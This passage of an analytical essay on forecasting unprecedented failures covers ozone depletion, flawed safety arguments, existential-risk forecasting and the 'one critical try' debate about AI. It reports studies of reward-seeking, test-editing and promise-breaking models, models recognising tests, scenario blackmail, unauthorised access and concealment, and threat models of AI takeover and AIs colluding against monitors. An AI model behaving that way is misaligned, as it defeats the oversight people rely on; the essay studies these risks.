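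Nobody had observed any such loss, but other scientists could check the steps separately. Instruments on balloons found CFCs in the stratosphere and confirmed that sunlight was breaking them apart. They also found chlorine monoxide, a short-lived compound that the first half of the reaction should produce and the second half should use up. The United States banned CFCs as spray-can propellants in 1978, but other uses kept growing and world production stayed at about a million tonnes a year. In 1982 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that production at 1977 levels would eventually destroy 5 to 7% of the world's ozone, and public interest faded.

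In May 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that the ozone layer over Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring. The loss was far greater than anyone had calculated, and scientists at first disagreed about whether it was natural. Crutzen and others traced it to reactions on cloud particles that form in the extremely cold air over the pole. These reactions greatly speed up the destruction of ozone, but earlier calculations had covered only reactions between gases. In 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited production of CFCs, and they later agreed to ban the most dangerous ones from 1996, with extra time for developing countries.

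The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences says that Molina and Rowland were right in all essentials, and they did correctly identify which chemicals were dangerous and why. In the late 1980s, satellites and other instruments detected the loss they had predicted in the upper stratosphere. But their theory gave no reason to expect a hole over Antarctica, and it badly underestimated how fast ozone could disappear there. Checking each step in the theory showed that those steps were real, but could not show that the theory included every step.

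The damage had also begun before anyone predicted it. *The emergence of human influence on the ozone layer by the 1960s* estimates that instruments as good as today's satellites could have detected ozone loss over the tropics by the late 1950s. The cause was carbon tetrachloride, a solvent that industry used heavily before CFCs became common. A failure can therefore seem unprecedented because nobody can detect it.

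Preventing a failure makes the original forecast harder to check. In 1971 the chemist Harold Johnston warned that a planned fleet of supersonic airliners could damage the ozone layer, but the plans collapsed for other reasons, so nobody found out how much damage the airliners would have done. To estimate what the Montreal Protocol's limits on CFCs have prevented, scientists have to compare the real atmosphere with a simulated one. *Quantifying the ozone and ultraviolet benefits already achieved by the Montreal Protocol* (Chipperfield, Dhomse and colleagues, 2015) estimated that without the treaty, ozone loss would have been much worse by 2013, with a deep hole over the Arctic as well. The researchers expected the Antarctic hole to disappear by about 2050.

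### A famine forecast that failed

In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the American biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death during the 1970s, despite any emergency programmes started by then. The world population did keep growing quickly, as he expected, from about 3.5 billion in 1968 to 4.4 billion in 1980. Famines killed many people in the 1970s, but far fewer than he predicted, and world food production grew faster than the population.

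Both forecasts sounded alarming, came from respected scientists and had critics, so it would have been hard to tell them apart on those grounds. But Molina and Rowland's argument consisted mostly of chemical steps that scientists could test in a laboratory or with a balloon within a few years. Ehrlich's depended on what farmers, plant breeders and governments would do, and his assumption that they could not raise output fast enough already looked doubtful. In the year his book came out, new wheat varieties helped India harvest about a third more wheat than its previous record.

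People would also respond differently to the two problems as each worsened. When food runs short, prices rise, which gives farmers a reason to grow more if they can. This feedback is imperfect, since starving people often cannot pay, but it works against a worldwide shortage. The ozone layer had no similar protection, because companies that made spray cans lost no money as it thinned and their customers noticed nothing.

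Molina and Rowland also said what would happen if CFC use continued, which left room for people to prevent it. Ehrlich said the famines would come regardless. One pair of cases cannot establish a rule, and some forecasts that depend on human behaviour turn out to be correct. Still, anyone comparing the two forecasts in the mid-1970s could have seen that only Molina and Rowland's was passing its intermediate tests.

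### When the argument itself is wrong

A safety report may conclude that an experiment has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the chance of a catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

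Suppose that the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that the risk would be one in 10,000 if it were. Then

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.01 × 10⁻⁷,

or about one in ten million. That is about 100 times the figure in the report, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Making the original calculation more impressive would barely help. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano once spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk on the safety of particle colliders. With the same doubts about the argument, the total would still be about one in ten million.

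Allowing for mistakes in the report will nearly always raise an estimate of one in a billion, because the estimate has almost no room to fall. If the estimate were 50%, a flaw could just as easily mean that the report overstated the risk as that it understated it.

Serious mistakes are not especially rare. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They divide errors into mistakes of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old rested on incomplete theory, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the planet. In the Castle Bravo accident of 1954, an American nuclear bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, because its designers' model left out the contribution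 of one form of lithium. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because of a calculation error in which one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

The risk if the argument fails is the hardest number to estimate. The table varies only this number and keeps the report's figure of one in a billion and the one in 1,000 chance of a flaw.

| Risk if the argument is flawed | Total risk | Compared with the report |
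|---|---|---|
| One in a billion | One in a billion | The same |
| One in a million | Two in a billion | Twice as high |
| One in 10,000 | About one in ten million | About 100 times as high |
| One in 1,000 | About one in a million | About 1,000 times as high |

The last row is Ord and colleagues' own example. They admit that people have very little idea what this number should be for a particle collider, and the table shows how much depends on it. A bad argument can still have a true conclusion, so if someone makes an arithmetic mistake when calculating that a bridge is safe, the bridge is usually still safe.

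Some people feared that the RHIC, an American collider, might create strange matter, a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. An influential analysis put the risk below two in a billion for each year of operation. The analysis had about thirty steps, so even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance that the argument was wrong somewhere. The collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that the safety case ignored the anthropic shadow. Ord and colleagues call this a demonstrated flaw. If Thomas is right that the Earth's survival counts as evidence, it was hardly a flaw at all. In any case, Tegmark and Bostrom's corrected limit was lower than the original one, at one in a trillion. The episode is good evidence that experts can overlook an objection for years, but it does little to show that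 the objections they overlook point to real danger.

Independent arguments can reduce the problem. A 2008 study of whether the Large Hadron Collider, near Geneva, might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth gave three reasons for confidence. Such a black hole should evaporate almost at once. If it did not, it should keep an electric charge, and the Earth would long ago have trapped similar ones created by cosmic rays, and it has survived. If it also lost its charge, any black hole able to grow quickly would have destroyed dense old stars that astronomers can still see. If each argument had an independent one in 100 chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million. But the first two both rest on current theories of black holes, so one mistake might defeat both. The argument from old stars adds more because it draws on observations.

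Experience can eventually show which of two risk estimates was better. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, recalls that NASA's managers said they aimed for a one in 100,000 risk of losing a space shuttle, while engineers put the actual risk at about one in 100. NASA went on to lose two shuttles in 135 flights. The chance of losing at least two would have been less than one in a million at the managers' figure and about 39% at the engineers' figure.

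This correction matters when there is a plausible mechanism for disaster and the stakes are enormous. An extra one-in-ten-million chance of a house fire would be too small to be worth considering. Nor does the correction rule out every action, even though nobody can prove with certainty that dropping a pencil will not end the world. Ord and colleagues argue that without a plausible mechanism, holding on to the pencil is just as likely to be disastrous, so the two possibilities cancel out.

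### Building a failure in order to study it

Researchers can sometimes produce a suspected failure on a small scale. One such failure in AI is reward-seeking. Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's work and training strengthens whatever scored well. The developers hope the model will learn to do the task properly, but it might instead learn to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. The two kinds of model behave the same way as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. The difference could matter when the grader makes mistakes or is no longer there.

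*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that separates the two. The researchers change what a model believes about its grader and see whether its behaviour changes too. To change the belief, they train the model further on thousands of invented documents, such as company memos and news articles, that describe the grader's supposed preferences. A prompt would be simpler, but the model might not believe the claim or might recognise the test.

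One copy of the model learns that the grader likes single quotation marks in computer code while users like double ones. Another copy learns the reverse. Either kind of mark works equally well, so the model has no practical reason to prefer one. The researchers then subtract:

gap = share of programs with single marks when the grader likes them − share with single marks when users like them.

A large positive gap means that the model sides with the grader, and a negative one means that it sides with users.

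The researchers needed models with known loyalties to check whether the test worked. They built three from gpt-oss-120b, a model that OpenAI lets anyone download. For each, they told the model to act for one party (the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership) and gave it tasks in which the parties wanted different things. They kept the attempts that pleased the chosen party and had the model rewrite its reasoning as if pleasing that party were its own goal. Then they trained a fresh copy on the results. AI researchers call such models "model organisms", after the flies and mice that biologists study.

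The researchers found a mistake in the first version of the test by trying it on models whose loyalties they already knew. That version described only one party's preference at a time. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain coding style, concluded that the leadership would want to obey the law, and adopted the style. It seemed loyal to the law when it was still trying to please the leadership, and researchers who didn't know its loyalty might have trusted the wrong answer. The researchers fixed this by describing two parties with conflicting preferences.

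The improved test usually identified the right loyalty. On short programming tasks, the model built to please the grader sided with the grader over users by 81 percentage points in one choice of style. The exception was the model built to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to how they built it, because the original model already favoured the grader. They may be right, but a check is less strict when researchers can explain away a wrong answer afterwards.

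A fairer trial used two models that another group, Redwood Research, had trained. Both had learned to cheat on programming tasks by editing the files that checked their work. With that training, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 points to 86 in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other.

The researchers then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, even though finishing the job meant using it. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finished work and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and 9% of the time if it had learned the reverse. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. On 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions also followed the grader's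 style preferences more closely, while their choices in conflicts between other parties changed much less. This difference makes it less likely that the later versions had simply become better at absorbing documents.

These experiments show that reinforcement learning can make a model's honesty depend on what it predicts the grader will reward, but they cannot show how often this happens in products people use. The results for o3 come from a single training run without the safety training a finished product would receive, and most of the tasks were short. The test also requires further training, and the resulting model may differ from the original in unintended ways.

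Passing the test would be less informative than failing it. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents many times before the method worked, so a gap of zero in a new model might mean only that the documents had not changed what it believed. A more capable model might also realise that someone had planted its beliefs and hide its preferences. Checking the test on models built to be reward-seeking is useful, but they may be easier to catch than a model that became reward-seeking by itself, because they probably learned fairly shallow habits from a small amount of training. Researchers also cannot build failures that no one has thought of.

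### Forecasting without feedback

When there is no experiment to run, governments and companies often ask experts for a probability. Weather forecasters are good at giving probabilities partly because they find out the next day whether it rained. A common measure of their accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if it rained and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who says 70% scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry, and over hundreds of days the better forecasters can be identified by their lower average scores.

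Now suppose that one forecaster gives a 1% chance of human extinction by 2100 and another gives 6%. Nobody could score the forecasts after an extinction, so they can be scored only if humanity survives to 2100, when both forecasters will probably be dead. The first forecaster would then have the better score, but survival was only about 5% more likely on her forecast than on the other, so it would be weak evidence that hers was more accurate.

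In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose a substitute for the missing feedback. The organisers divide skilled forecasters into two groups that cannot communicate with each other, ask each person to predict the other group's median answer, and pay those who come closest. If each forecaster expects the others to work hard and report what they find, her best strategy is to do the same.

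The method depends heavily on that expectation. Suppose three people forecast deaths from pandemics over the next century and win a prize only if their answers match. They could all answer zero without doing any work, all use the first number they find online, say 100 million, or all build a careful model and arrive at 500 million. Nobody gains by changing only their own answer, so all three outcomes are stable. Karger and colleagues show that one person who always does the work can be enough to lead the others to do it too, provided that they know such a person is taking part and expect careful work to lead to the same answer.

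They tested the idea on questions whose answers could be checked. In June 2021, 1,284 people forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including COVID cases, oil prices and the weather. Some could win a prize for being closest to the real outcome, and others for being closest to the forecasts of a panel of "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. For the rest, prizes were awarded at random. On the main measure, the first two groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the third. On a second measure, which covered the whole range of outcomes each person thought possible, the group trying to match the panel did slightly worse than the group trying to predict the real outcome.

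The experiment shows that people will make an effort to match a good panel, but not that the panel is good at questions about the next century. The superforecasters had earned their reputation on questions with answers, and they were the most accurate group in the experiment. On questions that are never answered, a group can share a mistake indefinitely, and reciprocal scoring will reward everyone who shares it. Agreement between groups is also weaker evidence than usual when the organisers are paying people to agree.

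### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest attempt to forecast human extinction ran from June to October 2022. It brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war, and offered prizes for persuading others. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the median forecasts for the period up to 2100.

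| | Catastrophe | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 20% | 6% |
| Superforecasters | 9% | 1% |

A catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. Few people changed their minds, even those who took part in the most discussion.

The participants also had to predict each other's forecasts, and those who did this best gave lower estimates of every risk. Supporters of reciprocal scoring could take this as a reason to trust the lower estimates, but predicting other people's forecasts is a different skill from predicting events, and the tournament cannot yet show that being good at one makes people better at the other.

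Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, argue that the lack of movement in the forecasts would be strange if people were carefully weighing the evidence. It makes more sense if they were looking for support for what they already believed and were unlikely to be corrected by an embarrassing result. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They also overestimated how worried the others were.

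Selection may explain some of the gap between the groups. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on extinction risks, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out. The form of the question may matter too. In a separate survey, members of the public gave estimates about a million times lower when asked for odds, such as one in 10,000, instead of percentages. Experts are probably less easily swayed, but when the results came out, nobody had tested by how much.

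By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both experts and superforecasters had underestimated AI. An AI system reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which experts had given a probability of 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%. Across four measures of AI progress, experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. Both groups overestimated green technology, the experts by more. Experts forecast that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and superforecasters forecast 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

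The two groups were about equally accurate across all the questions. People whose answers were more accurate were no more likely than others to give high or low estimates of long-term risk. The superforecasters' mistakes about AI weaken their low estimate of AI risk if that estimate depended on slow progress, but faster progress alone does not show how dangerous AI will be.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat the simple rule of predicting no change. The rule did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. It would do equally well on any unprecedented failure until that failure occurred, so a good score on such questions may only show that a forecaster expects the future to resemble the past. The next set of questions will be resolved in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom says that artificial general intelligence exists.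 Experts gave this a probability of 9% and superforecasters 1%.

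## Failures that allow only one attempt

If humanity died out, nobody would be left to score the forecasts or learn from the failure. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) defined an existential risk as one that could wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth, or permanently and drastically limit what it could become. He concluded that trial and error cannot work for such risks. People have learned to live with epidemics, road accidents and poisonous foods because these have happened many times and left survivors. With an existential risk, he wrote, there is "no opportunity to learn from errors", so people have to foresee the danger and pay to prevent it.

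His earliest man-made example is the first atomic bomb test, in 1945. Some scientists had worried that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Only the test itself could have settled the question by experiment, so they relied on calculations. These were right, unlike the calculations for the Castle Bravo bomb test nine years later.

The philosopher Toby Ord took up the argument in his book *The Precipice* (2020). He told the interviewer Andy Fitch that scientists trying to measure a one-in-a-hundred risk might want a thousand trials, to see about ten bad outcomes. For extinction they have to rely on indirect evidence, which leaves more room for overreaction. A society that believes it must not fail even once may forbid too much and not notice what it has lost.

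Ord also sees a political difficulty, because disasters create much of the will to prevent the next one. In Axios' *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic* (2020), he says that trial and error works only while people can "still feel the sting of the last error". A pandemic that comes once a century can therefore catch people unprepared, even though many people survived earlier ones.

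Bostrom's claim is too strong if it means that people cannot practise. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, a harmless asteroid about 160 metres wide, and shortened its orbit around a larger asteroid by about half an hour. Engineers can repeat such experiments, and nobody dies if one fails. But an asteroid ten kilometres wide, roughly the size of the one that killed the dinosaurs, would have about 240,000 times the volume of Dimorphos. People can learn by trial and error right up to the fatal case, though this helps only to the extent that the lessons still apply there.

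### The argument about AI

A long dispute about AI turns on the same point. The argument that people will get only one attempt at making very powerful AI safe has four premises:

1. Some failures of AI would be irrecoverable.
2. If development continues, it will reach a point where such failures are possible.
3. Failure at that point is not already very unlikely.
4. Evidence gathered before that point does not transfer well enough to make it unlikely.

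If all four hold, people will at some point run a serious risk that they cannot correct afterwards. *Won't we just muddle through, like always?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, briefly argues that the world usually muddles through by trial and error, but that here the early errors would leave no survivors.

Few people deny that some failures could be irrecoverable. For example, an AI that had taken control of the world could stop anyone from building a better one. A deadline is easily confused with this kind of failure, but it may leave time for more than one attempt. If astronomers discover an asteroid ten years before it hits, engineers may have time to launch a spacecraft, see whether it worked and launch another. With six months' notice, they may have time for one launch or none. The number of attempts depends on how quickly people can correct a mistake compared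 with how quickly the danger grows.

A danger that arrives gradually can still allow only one attempt. France spent much of the 1930s building the Maginot Line fortifications. In May 1940 the German army came through the Ardennes forest, where French commanders had expected the terrain to delay an attack until they could bring up troops. France signed an armistice six weeks later. The German divisions arrived one after another, but France could not have redesigned its defences between the first and the last. Yudkowsky uses this example against people who expect AI to improve gradually and conclude that there will be plenty of time to learn.

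It is less certain that development will ever reach the dangerous point. Bostrom's later "vulnerable world hypothesis" holds that if technology keeps advancing, people will eventually gain abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless policing and international cooperation become much stronger. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) contrasts this with a "friendly world hypothesis", which holds that such abilities are extremely unlikely ever to appear.

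Nielsen considers the question open, and he imagines a planet where a peaceful history would not help answer it. The air is carbon dioxide, which smothers ordinary fires, and the sand is magnesium with a thin coating that keeps it from reacting. The inhabitants have never seen a fire. But anyone who made a little oxygen and a strong spark could ignite the sand. It would burn hot enough to take more oxygen from the carbon dioxide, and the fire would spread across the planet. Only someone who knew a lot of chemistry would see the danger, and that person would also know how to start the fire.

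In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, Joe Carlsmith argues that the dangerous point comes when an AI first gains a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning roughly that it could kill or disempower everyone if it tried. Until then, people are safe from a takeover whatever the AI wants, because an attempt would fail, but from then on their safety depends on the AI not wanting to take over. He adds that people will not necessarily know when they have reached that point.

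Carlsmith also explains why having one attempt need not be frightening. Anyone who drinks from a new bottle of water has one attempt to find out whether it contains a deadly poison, and cannot learn from a bad result. People drink anyway because poison is so unlikely. A small experiment near a supervolcano might in principle set off an eruption that ended humanity, but scientists can reasonably go ahead if the evidence makes this extremely unlikely. The argument about AI therefore needs a reason to think that failure is realistically possible.

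Yudkowsky's reason is that developers understand their own models poorly, which also makes him doubt that they would learn from warning shots. He compares them to alchemists, who had many working recipes but could not say why they worked or when a new one would fail. This ignorance does not make a takeover probable, but it does distinguish a new AI model from a bottle of water, which comes from the same process as millions of harmless bottles before it.

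### Viking 1 and Mars Observer

Yudkowsky illustrates the problem of transfer with two NASA missions to Mars. Engineers could not reach the Viking 1 lander to repair it, so its designers gave it a way to receive new software by radio. On 11 November 1982, after the lander had spent six years on Mars, controllers sent an update to protect its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive a correction, so controllers could not undo the mistake, and they never regained contact.

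Mars Observer cost $813 million and launched in September 1992. Controllers lost contact with it eleven months later, three days before it was due to enter orbit. Most likely, fuel and oxidiser vapours slowly leaked past a valve during the flight, collected in the pipes, and exploded as the spacecraft prepared to fire its engine. NASA had experience from earlier probes, understood the physics of gases very well, and could test equipment in vacuum chambers, but those chambers could not reproduce eleven months of leaking in near-weightlessness.

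Viking 1 is a warning for anyone who plans to correct a powerful AI after switching it on, because the plan works only as long as the AI doesn't interfere with the means of correction. Mars Observer is a warning about testing. Yudkowsky thinks AI developers are in a worse position than NASA was, because they understand their models far less well than NASA understood gases, and because a model, unlike a gas, could work against the people studying it.

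Two failures chosen to make a point are weak evidence of how often such failures happen. Viking 1's designers planned for about 90 days on the surface, but it lasted more than six years. In 2024 engineers repaired Voyager 1, which NASA launched in 1977, by sending it new software from more than 20 billion kilometres away. Remote correction often works, but even after many successes, one correction can make any further correction impossible.

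People sometimes get difficult things right the first time. Carlsmith says they usually do this by practising in safer settings that resemble the dangerous one, and he gives the moon landing as an example. Before Apollo 11, NASA had landed five uncrewed Surveyor spacecraft on the moon, and the crew of Apollo 10 had flown a lunar lander to within about 15 kilometres of the surface. Apollo 11's crew were the first to fly those last 15 kilometres, but earlier crews had already flown most of the journey.

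Apollo 10 rehearsed the moon landing under the same gravity that Apollo 11 faced, but a rehearsal with AI may not match the real conditions so well. Yudkowsky compares it to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether you can trust them with a billion. A thief who hopes to get the billion has a good reason to repay the ten, and an AI may likewise behave well in a test in order to be trusted later.

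### Learning something and learning enough

Several researchers think talk of a "first critical try" makes people undervalue the tries that aren't critical. Paul Christiano, who works on alignment (the problem of giving AI systems the aims their developers intend), expects people to learn a lot about it through experiments and ordinary trial and error. Sam Marks, another alignment researcher, wrote that AI systems may start deceiving people before they are any good at it, which would give developers some chances to improve their methods. Carlsmith expects people to learn from failures that leave survivors, including cases where an AI is caught trying to take over.

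Yudkowsky replies that he never denied that developers will learn something from weaker models. He thinks the question is whether they will learn enough. NASA learned a great deal from its earlier probes, but Mars Observer still failed, though it would have failed much sooner without those lessons.

Suppose that the first AI able to take over would have a 50% chance of doing so if nobody had learned anything beforehand. If experiments on weaker models remove 90% of that risk, a 5% chance remains, and if they remove 99%, a 0.5% chance remains. People could agree that the experiments were very valuable and still disagree about whether to switch the system on, because they disagree about how much risk remains. We can't work out that amount from analogies with spacecraft.

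### How far lessons about AI have carried over

The safety record of AI so far comes from models that probably could not have caused an irrecoverable failure. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, reviewed Anthropic's August 2026 assessment of the risks from its own models. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was indeed low as of July. Their main reason was the models' limited abilities, rather than the success of safeguards or alignment training. They called the assessment "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

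If a system is safe only because it lacks the ability to cause harm, its safety so far is little evidence of what will happen once it gains that ability. The METR review does not suggest that a more capable model would misbehave, but it leaves open whether one would.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) cites the company's experience with earlier models as one reason for thinking that its models are very unlikely to have severe, hidden misalignment across many situations. This reasoning relies on lessons from earlier models transferring to newer ones. The limitations Anthropic lists include that abilities and inclinations might change suddenly as models grow, and that models might recognise tests more often than the company believes.

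AI abilities are also growing quickly. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe through automated research, but calls it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR has estimated that AI is speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. At that rate, two years of research at the old pace would take a little over one year, leaving less time to learn from models that are too weak to be dangerous. Mowshowitz still tentatively agreed in November that the misalignment risk from Anthropic's newest model was low.

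A model that recognises tests can appear better behaved than it is. In a talk called *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the researcher Neel Nanda recalls that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed 0% misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's tests. It turned out that the model had realised when it was being tested. Suppose that a model would misbehave in one real situation out of ten, but recognises 95% of tests and always behaves well in those. It would fail one test in 200 on average, and a developer who ran 200 tests would have more than a one-in-three chance of seeing no failures.

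More realistic tests should help. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes how the company changed its auditing software to make tests more realistic. It also describes an experiment in which the company's audits caught models that researchers had trained to sabotage the company openly. A model that hid its sabotage would be harder to catch.

Models can also mistake reality for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four occasions when Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during security exercises. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. If a model acts less cautiously when it thinks it is in a simulation, developers also need to know how it behaves when it mistakes a real system for a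 simulated one.

These incidents support Christiano's view to some extent, because Anthropic was able to study them and notify the organisations affected. But the company looked in too few places in its first search, which covered about 141,000 transcripts, and missed a case from January 2026 that it found only in August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

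Attempts to train bad behaviour out of models provide more direct evidence about transfer. In one fictional scenario, designed to leave the model few alternatives, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail a company executive in 96 of 100 runs. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of safety research, training models on similar scenarios reduces misbehaviour on the test but not in separate audits. Such training therefore adds little safety and makes the test less useful.

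In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic described training that carried over better. They trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. This cut the models' own misbehaviour to about zero on one test of fictional dilemmas, even though the test put them in a very different situation from giving advice. Training on documents about how Anthropic wants Claude to act, and why, also helped, as did training on stories about AIs behaving well.

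The result is encouraging because the models seem to have learned something more general than which answers to avoid. However, Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that models might already know the original blackmail test, and that progress on it did not guarantee safety in other situations. Exame also describes later simulations with new scenarios, including one in which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro took unauthorised actions in 19 of 20 runs and concealed 11 of them. The researchers had picked scenarios likely to expose failures, so these numbers are a poor guide to everyday use, but they show that a new scenario can reveal many failures.

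Other training has carried over poorly to new situations. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes giving a model extra documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AIs partway through its training. The documents about bad behaviour made the model worse in situations close to those in the documents, but it is partly reassuring that this effect tended to disappear after later training in reasoning. On more realistic conversations and tasks, it made little difference which kind of document the model had read. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey, setting out the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

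How widely a lesson generalizes seems to depend on what developers teach and how they teach it, and they mostly find out by trying. These experiments looked at transfer between situations, but the one-attempt argument also depends on transfer from models that could not take over to one that could. Nobody has tested that, and a full test would require creating the danger. Researchers can come closer by checking whether results from each generation of models predict the behaviour of the next, as Højmark and colleagues began to do with successive versions of o3.

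According to *Returning to ARC*, an essay on AI alignment research, even optimists about monitoring and control typically expect these methods to break down eventually, once people without trustworthy advice can no longer recognise malicious behaviour even when it is pointed out to them. Nobody knows when that will happen, and different methods could fail at about the same time.

The evidence makes it plausible, but does not prove, that lessons from weaker AI will not transfer well enough. Some lessons have transferred, which counts against the most pessimistic views, but others have not, so it is hard to rely on any particular lesson.

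### Keeping AI failures recoverable

If an AI's motives are hard to confirm, people can try to limit what it could do with bad ones. Carlsmith suggests working to ensure that no single AI can ever take over. Power would remain spread among many people and systems, and defences would have to improve along with AI. A rogue AI might still do serious damage, but it would fail to take over, and people could learn from the attempt.

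Much of the resistance to an AI takeover might have to come from other AIs. Stopping a superhuman hacker may require a superhuman defender, and supervising an AI whose work nobody can follow may require another AI. These systems might then be able to take over together, even though none could do so alone. Carlsmith suggests preventing them from coordinating, for example by denying them communication channels that people cannot monitor, though he expects this to be hard if the systems are far more intelligent than people.

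They might also seek power at the same time without any agreement. A war could create an opportunity for many systems at once, or one system's rebellion could encourage others to join. If two attempts come six months apart, people may have dealt with the first before the second begins, but a gap of a few days may be too short.

Suppose ten AIs guard one another, and each has a 10% chance of having bad motives. If these chances are independent, the chance that all ten have bad motives is one in ten billion. If the AIs share a flaw because developers trained them in the same way, that chance could be close to 10%. Knight and Leveson's programs failed together far more often than independence would predict, which is a reason to take the higher figure seriously.

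Yudkowsky objects that any such arrangement also has to work the first time, since nobody will get to design another if it fails badly enough. This is true, but the arrangement can still help by requiring more things to go wrong before a failure becomes irrecoverable. A rogue AI may also have to succeed at its first attempt, since people could shut it down if it fails, and it may never have been able to test the defences it has to overcome. This would help people less if they caught one AI and left similar ones running.

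### Repeated attempts

Surviving one attempt would not end the danger, because developers could go on to build a still more powerful AI that was also able to take over. If each attempt carries a 1% risk of irrecoverable failure, the chance of surviving 100 attempts is

0.99^100 ≈ 37%.

The chance of surviving 1,000 is about one in 23,000.

Ord puts the risk of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six, the same odds as Russian roulette. A review of *The Precipice* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reports his conclusion that humanity cannot keep taking a risk this large. If the risk stayed at one in six per century, humanity would have an even chance of lasting another 380 years.

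To survive in the long run, people would have to keep reducing the risk. Let p₁ be the risk of the first attempt, p₂ the risk of the second for people who survived the first, and so on. The chance of surviving n attempts is

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

When the risks are small, the chance of surviving every attempt is close to e^−(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ), so it depends on the sum of the risks. If that sum approaches a limit as attempts continue, the chance of surviving them all stays above zero, as long as no single attempt is certain to fail. If the sum grows without limit, the chance falls towards zero.

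A risk can keep falling, but too slowly to prevent eventual failure. Suppose the risk is 1 in 6 in the first century, 1 in 12 in the second, 1 in 18 in the third, and so on. The sum of these risks grows without limit, though very slowly. If the risk instead halves every century, the sum never exceeds 1 in 3. The table compares these cases with a constant risk.

| Risk per century, starting at one in six | Chance of surviving 10 centuries | 100 centuries | 1,000 centuries |
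|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 16% | About 1 in 80 million | Practically zero |
| Falls to a half, a third, a quarter and so on | 60% | 41% | 28% |
| Halves every century | 70% | 70% | 70% |

If the risk halves each century, about nine-tenths of the total danger comes in the first three centuries, so early reductions matter most. The starting level also matters. If the first attempt carried a 1% risk and later risks followed the slower decline, the chance of survival would eventually approach zero, but it would take about 10^30 attempts to fall to half, which is safe enough in practice. People can also limit the total risk by making fewer attempts.

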